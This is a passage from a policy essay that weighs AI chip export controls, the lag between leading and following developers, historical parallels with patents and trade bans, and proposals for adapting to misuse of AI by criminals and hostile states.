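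Distillation also makes the gap smaller than the difference in computing power would suggest. Benchmarks may understate the gap, because a developer can train for the skills that popular tests measure. Epoch's estimate of a longer gap in cybersecurity suggests that three months is not typical of every ability. Both comparisons also leave out unreleased models.

### How long a shortage of compute delays a developer

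A chip shortage that left a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could, on its own, delay it by about 15 months in reaching a given capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold a year. If the leader first reaches a capability with compute C, a newcomer t years later needs only C/6^t. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can therefore reach that capability when 6^t = 10, which gives t = ln 10/ln 6, or about 1.29 years.

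The answer depends on the leader's advantage and on the pace of algorithmic progress. The table gives the delay in months.

| Leader's compute advantage | Compute needed falls 3-fold a year | Falls 6-fold a year | Falls 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 times | 18 | 11 | 8 |
| 10 times | 25 | 15 | 12 |

The calculation assumes that the follower's compute never grows. If it doubled every year, the delay would shrink from 15 months to 11. The calculation also assumes that the follower gets every new algorithm as soon as the leader does. If the leader kept its methods secret for six months, and the follower developed nothing comparable itself, the delay would rise from 15 months to 21. The sixfold figure is an average, and progress on a particular capability may be faster or slower. The calculation also leaves out distillation and differences in data, staff and skill.

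A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute needs 15 months to reach the leader's current capability, but the leader also improves during that time. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of better algorithms. The access effect is that more developers can reach a given level of performance, and the performance effect is that developers who already have a lot of compute can do more with it. When the follower reaches the old capability, the leader has 15 months of algorithmic improvements and still has ten times the compute. If nothing else changes, the follower stays 15 months behind indefinitely.

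The purpose of the control determines whether a fixed level of capability or relative strength matters more. If the aim is to keep others from building models that can help make a biological weapon, chip controls can only postpone the date when they succeed. Pilz, Heim and Brown expect the developers with the most compute to discover dangerous capabilities first, which would give everyone else some time to prepare. In military competition, a lasting shortage of chips can preserve a lead even though rivals can eventually reach any given capability.

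The lag in months can also shrink while the compute advantage stays the same. If both developers tripled their compute every year, a tenfold advantage would give a lead of about 10 months instead of 15, because both would be moving faster. A shorter lag therefore doesn't prove that the controls have stopped working.

On the original assumptions, Raschka's three-month gap corresponds to a compute advantage of only about 1.6 times, far less than the fivefold national difference in Pilz and Sanders's data. One likely reason is that a country's total compute limits the training of a single model less than it limits everything else its developers do. Training with 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would take about 33,000 H200s running at 40% of their top speed. If a million restricted chips have reached China, one developer could train such a model with a small fraction of them. The shortage would then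 limit how many experiments Chinese researchers can run and how many customers they can serve, which is what Lin complained about.

Kaplan's account of Anthropic's models fits this. He writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that outsiders have usually overestimated how much compute went into training Claude. Anthropic supports strict chip controls, so it has no obvious reason to play down training compute. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers have to test new algorithms on real chips, so a developer with fewer chips may discover fewer of them. The assumption that both sides improve equally fast would then be wrong, and the true delay could be longer than the one in the table.

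### The case for the controls

The best argument for the controls is that they limit how much a rival's armed forces, hackers or researchers can do with an AI capability they already have. A Chinese developer that trains an excellent model still needs chips to run it, and with a tenth as many chips it can serve roughly a tenth as many users or run a tenth as many AI agents. Comparing each country's best model would not show this effect.

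Supporters can also point out that the United States has never applied the controls consistently. Nvidia sold slightly weakened chips for the first year, data centres abroad rented out the restricted ones until November 2026, and the government approved H200 sales in between. The evidence so far therefore shows only what inconsistently applied controls can do. Reporting carried by AsiaOne concludes that even these controls have helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, although Chinese companies are finding workarounds. The developers' complaints and the difference in computing power make that conclusion plausible.

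Leaks in the export controls may be hard to stop, because buyers will keep looking for ways to get chips and American companies will keep lobbying to sell them. The controls work only if officials, suppliers and foreign governments all support them for years, so it is fairer to judge them by what governments have achieved in practice than by an ideal version.

### Whether the controls helped Chinese chipmakers

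Critics argue that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers they couldn't otherwise have won. Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, names Huawei and Cambricon among the beneficiaries. The article is an investment column, and Chinese firms may not be able to fill all of the market that Nvidia leaves open. But the critics' reasoning is sound. Moving software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's is expensive, and few companies would do it while they could buy Nvidia's better chips. After the H20 ban and its reversal in 2025, any Chinese customer could see that its supply might stop without warning.

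The Chinese government wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. It set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014 and announced targets for domestic production the next year. It has also pushed Chinese companies to buy from domestic suppliers. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that regulators had told large technology companies to stop buying one of the chips Nvidia made for China. Some of Huawei's new customers would therefore have come even without export controls.

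The American limits on chip sales also increase demand for Chinese chips, while the limits on manufacturing equipment restrict the number and quality of chips that Chinese factories can make. ASML has never been allowed to ship its most advanced machines to China. The controls most likely made Chinese companies switch to domestic chips sooner and made those chips improve more slowly. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales in one quarter of 2026, for a generation of chips that was no longer its best, suggests that Chinese chips were still not good enough or plentiful enough.

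That could change if Chinese factories learn to do without foreign equipment. The United States would then have lost both the sales and the means of control. This harm would come later than the policy's benefits, so four years of evidence is too little to rule it out.

### Whether they made training more efficient

DeepSeek's engineers worked around the H800's slow connections by writing software that kept the chips calculating while data was in transit. The controls clearly influenced that work, but it is less clear that they made Chinese developers more efficient overall, because every developer saves money by using less compute. American companies with plenty of chips have also improved their algorithms quickly, as Kaplan's account shows.

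DeepSeek also published its methods, so American developers could use them on much larger clusters. Pilz, Heim and Brown's reasoning implies that an efficiency gain available to everyone helps the follower reach capabilities the leader already has sooner, but does not remove the leader's advantage. The controls would have backfired in this respect only if a shortage of chips led Chinese developers to methods that they kept secret, or that nobody else would have found for years.

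### Open-weight models and dangerous users

Chip controls do much less to hinder criminals and terrorists. Someone who downloads a model needs only a few chips to run it, and can legally rent or buy them in most countries. The abandoned American control on model weights exempted open models, and China's draft exempts those already published. Kimi K3 is therefore available to anyone, although both governments regard AI as a matter of national security.

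The controls could still help indirectly by slowing the Chinese developers who publish the best open models. Raschka's figures suggest that if every Chinese open-weight model disappeared, the best remaining open model would be about six months behind the best closed models instead of three. Even completely successful controls would have gained defenders roughly three months, unless American developers had also stopped publishing their weights.

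## How far the historical evidence applies to AI

How long a restriction makes people wait for a technology depends on the technology as well as the law. The table compares seven cases on six features that affected the wait. A "free substitute" is an alternative that people can use without permission from whoever imposed the restriction. A "withheld model" is one that its developer makes available only to chosen users, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

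| | Watt's patent | Edison's lamp patent | Software patents | British machinery ban | Wartime secrecy orders | AI chip controls | Withheld AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A free substitute exists | Yes, the Newcomen engine | Yes, the stopper lamp | Usually | Later, Belgian machines | Sometimes | Only weaker, scarcer chips | Not at first |
| Use can be detected | Yes | Yes | In file formats, seldom in private code | Seldom at ports | Publication yes, private talk seldom | In large clusters, less so for smuggled chips | Yes, on the developer's computers |
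| It reaches across borders | No | Only through separate foreign patents | Only through separate foreign patents | Weakly | Yes, while the secret holds | Yes, through the few suppliers | Yes, until a rival catches up |
| The technology needs a scarce input or skill | Skilled builders | Skills that many firms had | No | Skilled workers | Varied | Advanced chip factories | Many chips to train, few to run |
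| It lasts long relative to the pace of improvement | Yes, 31 years | No, about 2 years of enforcement | Yes, up to 20 years | Yes, over a century | Up to 5 years | Yes, 4 years so far, with gaps | No, 2 months for Mythos Preview |
| It binds people who would do harm | Not its aim | Not its aim | Not its aim | Not its aim, and smugglers evaded it | Unclear for foreign governments | Chinese developers partly, criminals hardly | Yes, until they get an equal model |

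The last row matters most for preventing attacks. The patent cases provide no evidence on it because Watt, Edison and most owners of software patents wanted paying customers.

### Whether a chip is like a condenser

The history of patents is a good reason to doubt that law can contain AI training methods for long, but it doesn't show that all controls on AI must fail. Watt's and Edison's patents had modest effects on adoption. Watt's condenser was a design, so an engineer who had seen one could build another from ordinary materials, and only the courts could stop him. Its closest counterpart in AI is a training method, which a programmer can reproduce after reading a paper or talking to someone who knows it.

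Even for methods, the premise is only partly right. After courts struck down valuable patents, later inventors cited them about 50% more. The law can therefore slow improvement noticeably, even while people keep using what already exists.

An AI chip is much harder to copy than Watt's condenser. In an 80,000 Hours interview, Toner discusses a plan to sell hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips to the United Arab Emirates. Companies defend such sales by saying that China would otherwise supply the chips. Toner and the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, overstate the case when they reply that China can't make them, since Huawei sells AI chips. But Chinese factories don't yet make enough good ones to replace Nvidia's. By contrast, a mine owner who refused Watt's terms could order a Newcomen engine from a local craftsman.

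People who accept that chips are scarce still disagree about how much the scarcity helps in controlling AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that governments should treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to uranium. The uranium comparison works fairly well for training a frontier model but fails for running one that someone has already published.

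A control based on counting chips also gets harder to enforce as algorithms improve. Toner asks readers to imagine that the uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking until the traces in ordinary soil were enough. Inspectors would then have to watch everyone who owned a large plot of land. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling sixfold a year, a result that now takes 33,000 H200 chips would take about 150 after three years and about four after five. Nobody knows whether algorithms will keep improving that fast.

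The history of patents therefore doesn't show that chip controls must fail.

### When restriction leads to design-arounds

Restrictions prompt people to design around them. Westinghouse sold its stopper lamp within two days of losing in court, and programmers replaced the GIF format with PNG. Commentators often describe DeepSeek as a similar case. According to DW's *Where is the US-China AI 'race' heading in 2026* (2026), its app rivalled American models on important benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. The consultancy Rosa & Roubini (2026) suggests that American efforts to contain China may have accelerated Chinese innovation.

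A design-around defeats a restriction only if it is good enough and cheap enough. PNG was mostly better than GIF, but Westinghouse abandoned the stopper once it could legally make sealed bulbs. DeepSeek's software made better use of slow connections between chips, but it didn't provide more chips. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a US House committee that Chinese laboratories were short of compute because of export controls and because they had less capital. Hao Chen said in an interview published by the Harvard Kennedy School that American policy may harm American interests, but agreed that it has slowed the leading Chinese laboratories.

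How good a substitute has to be also depends on who wants it. Westinghouse had to satisfy customers who compared its lamps with GE's. A criminal group that wants to break into a hospital's computers needs only a model that can exploit one weakness, even if it is slow, expensive and otherwise worse than frontier models. Design-arounds are therefore a more serious problem for controls aimed at criminals than for controls meant to preserve a national lead.

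### Exclusive profits and a faster frontier

Exclusivity raises the owner's profits, which can pay for the next advance. In AI, it could therefore speed up the development of new capabilities while slowing the spread of existing ones. That would be a bad combination for anyone who wants society to have time to prepare. The historical evidence that exclusivity increases innovation is mixed. Some drugs would not exist without patents, but small software companies increased their research spending after the *Alice* ruling weakened their patents.

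AI developers can also turn exclusive control into progress by using a model to do research on its successor. METR, which evaluates AI models, studied this at Anthropic. It found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work on AI research probably caused most of the acceleration (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

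Suppose a withheld model doubles the speed of its owner's research while rivals continue at the old pace. After six months, the owner has made a year's progress and extended its lead by six months, leaving everyone else further behind the frontier. This example assumes that rivals have no comparable model, and much of the actual speedup in research may have come from models that customers could also buy.

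Secrecy can protect such a lead. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The redaction probably slows the spread of research methods, but it doesn't slow Anthropic.

Exclusivity can speed up progress at the frontier, because a developer that is the only seller of a capability can charge more for it and spend more on chips. A developer that withholds a model altogether gives up sales and has less to spend. The effect therefore depends on whether the developer sells the model, uses it internally or does neither.

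### Slow firms and fast attackers

The slow spread of electricity through factories is weak evidence about how soon a few dangerous people could use AI. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI will change the labour market slowly, because companies have to build products, reorganise work and deal with regulation. They don't extend the argument to misuse, pointing out that an attacker can do harm without going through that process.

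A country with a weak electrical industry could still be first with one military application of electricity. Russia was slow to adopt electricity, yet Ding and Dafoe report that it pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904.

Kapoor and Narayanan note that a biological attack takes materials, specialised equipment and practical know-how as well as a model. The know-how could be an obstacle, as it was for the French ironmaster who had to import Welsh workers. Hacking has fewer such obstacles because an attacker can test and use software entirely on a computer. Slow adoption of AI in laboratories might therefore be evidence about biological risk, but slow adoption in offices is almost no evidence about the risk of hacking.

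### Delay on AI's time scale

A delay that would have made little difference to steam can span a lot of progress in AI. METR measures that progress by a model's 50% time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

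Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the length of task that models can do doubles 1.9 times in seven months (7/3.6), which makes it almost four times as long (2^1.9). The table repeats the calculation for other delays and for the slower rate in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which found a doubling about every 131 days since 2023.

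| Delay | Growth in task length, doubling every 3.6 months | Growth in task length, doubling every 131 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months (restricted release of Mythos Preview) | 1.5 times | 1.4 times |
| 3 months (lag of the best open-weight model) | 1.8 times | 1.6 times |
| 7 months (estimated lead of Mythos Preview) | 3.8 times | 3.1 times |
| 15 months (lag from having a tenth of the leader's compute) | 18 times | 11 times |

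The fuel efficiency of the best Cornish engine rose elevenfold between 1772 and 1852, doubling every 23 years on average. At that rate, it would have doubled about 1.3 times during the 31 years of Watt's patent. The length of tasks AI can complete grows by more than that in seven months. This comparison is crude because fuel efficiency and task length measure very different things, and a doubling of one is not equivalent to a doubling of the other.

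Even within AI, equal multiples of task length are not equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks that take them 30. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

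The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%. Even with a 10% error, there would be between 1.8 and 2.2 doublings in seven months. The horizons are less reliable, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, more than four months of progress at the current rate.

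In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) objects that benchmarks exaggerate what models can do in real work. At an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from METR's results were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure for research tasks inside the company, and the gap was growing. In one of METR's newer tests, models designed evaluations for METR's researchers, who judged none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Training has improved AI fastest where a computer can check the answer, according to the same report. Hacking is probably closer to those tasks than to choosing a research project, because an attempt to break into a computer either works or doesn't.

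A seven-month delay is long for an AI developer but short for a hospital, because defenders have to work in calendar time. Suppose a hospital group needs a year to replace its vulnerable software, and attackers get a new hacking capability seven months after defenders first see it. The hospitals are then exposed for five months. By the time they finish, the length of tasks that frontier AI models can complete has grown about tenfold, and the group may already need to prepare for something else.

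### What to do with the time

Toner would use the adaptation buffer to prepare for capabilities that will soon be widely available. She suggests helping the operators of power grids and similar systems to improve their security, stockpiling protective equipment, and investing in vaccines that work against many viruses. To lengthen the buffer, she says developers could hold back open versions of new models for a while and test for dangerous capabilities earlier, so that preparations start sooner.

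Her best argument against a permanent ban, which underlies her uranium example, is that criminals need only a fixed level of capability and the cost of reaching it keeps falling. She accepts chip controls for a different purpose, to limit how many developers can build the largest clusters.

The strongest objection is that the buffer may be too short, as Toner admits. She wrote that a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. Open-weight models now trail the best public models by three to seven months. A model that can be downloaded may still be too large for a laptop, but a criminal group can rent a server to run it. A vaccine programme can't do much in half a year, so many of her measures have to begin before anyone has demonstrated the capability.

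Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists and small hostile states for much longer. Governments would license sales of advanced chips, record every resale and inspect data centres. Chips could also estimate their location by timing signals from several known points, and shut down if moved to a forbidden country. Developers would guard their models' parameters, and safeguards would block dangerous requests. For rivalry between great powers, they instead propose a standoff in which each side can sabotage any AI project that threatens it.

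Their case is strongest where a single attack could kill huge numbers of people, because a government can't learn from such an attack and do better next time. They argue that export controls on nuclear, chemical and biological materials have helped make catastrophes rare. They also cite a correlation of more than 95% between the compute used to train a model and its performance. This correlation supports restricting chips now, but it doesn't mean that a given capability will always need the same number of chips.

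Falling training costs and open-weight models are both serious objections to their plan. The November 2026 rule on remote access moved American policy closer to their proposals on chips, but neither the United States nor China has stopped developers from publishing the models that terrorists would be most likely to use.

Kapoor and Narayanan would put most of the effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. They point out that automated programs for finding software flaws have outperformed people for years, and that anyone could download them. Defenders had the same programs and better access to their own systems, so the programs became an important part of security. Resilience also protects people no matter where an attacker got the model, whereas a strategy that relies on one barrier fails completely if someone finds a cheaper way to train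 one.

One worry is how far enforcement would have to go. If restrictions on chips weren't enough, governments might next license models, ban open weights and limit what researchers could publish. A similar limit on information was proposed in 1995, when the first draft of an American bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. Congress eventually passed a narrower version, which applied to people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime.

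The best objection to resilience is that the American government has done little of the necessary work, as Kapoor and Narayanan concede in their essay. Schools, hospitals and small agencies remain badly defended, and an attacker needs to find only one of them. The earlier flaw-finding programs may also be a poor precedent, because most needed an expert to turn a flaw into an attack, while the newest AI models can often find the flaw and build the attack. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricted access can help in the short run, so they disagree with Toner less than the titles of their essays suggest. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already proposed adaptation as a complement to restrictions. They expected restrictions to become less feasible as more developers built advanced AI.

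The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studies a different problem, how countries turn a technology into economic growth. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) told a US Senate committee that a country's ability to adopt a technology matters more for growth than inventing it first. He sorted the measures in a global innovation index into innovation and adoption. China's average rank was 14th for innovation and 47th for adoption, while the United States ranked 12th and 27th. He recommended support for community colleges and for centres that help small businesses use AI. In a January 2026 interview, reposted as *China vs. USA* (2026), he still expected a "diffusion marathon" lasting decades.

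If Ding is right, delaying a rival's best model by a few months will hardly affect which economy grows faster. Chip controls could still matter, because companies need chips to run AI as well as to train it, and a shortage might slow adoption across the economy. Chan reports that China's policymakers care more about using AI throughout the economy than about building a system with general human-level abilities, which suggests such a shortage would hurt them.

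In 2023 Ding and his co-authors judged China's language models to be years behind, but the gap in public models is now a matter of months. That doesn't refute his argument about adoption, since a country can build excellent models that its factories seldom use. The main limit on his advice, which he stated himself, is that it applies less to security threats outside economic competition. For example, a well-trained workforce does not stop a terrorist from downloading a model.

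### What delay costs

A delay also keeps people from using AI for good purposes, as Bernardi and colleagues stress. How much they lose depends on what the restriction covers. Blocking requests for help with cyberattacks has little effect on most users, while withholding a whole model also takes it away from doctors, teachers and programmers. The loss also depends on timing, as it did for steam, which added little to British incomes until the middle of the nineteenth century. If AI is about to become much more useful, people will lose more from a year's delay than they would have in 2023.

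Restrictions also give power to whoever decides on the exceptions. A developer that keeps its best model to itself can use it to compete with companies that don't have access to it. A government that licenses models can favour developers it likes. Secrecy makes either kind of abuse harder to detect. METR could publish its main conclusions about Anthropic, but legislators who read the report can't examine most of the evidence behind them.

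Finally, a restriction can slow defenders, as in Commey's model. Early access for chosen organisations, as in Project Glasswing, helps people who use popular programs but does much less for a hospital that runs old software written for it alone. Nobody on the access list is likely to look for flaws in that software, and the hospital can't use the AI model to look for them.
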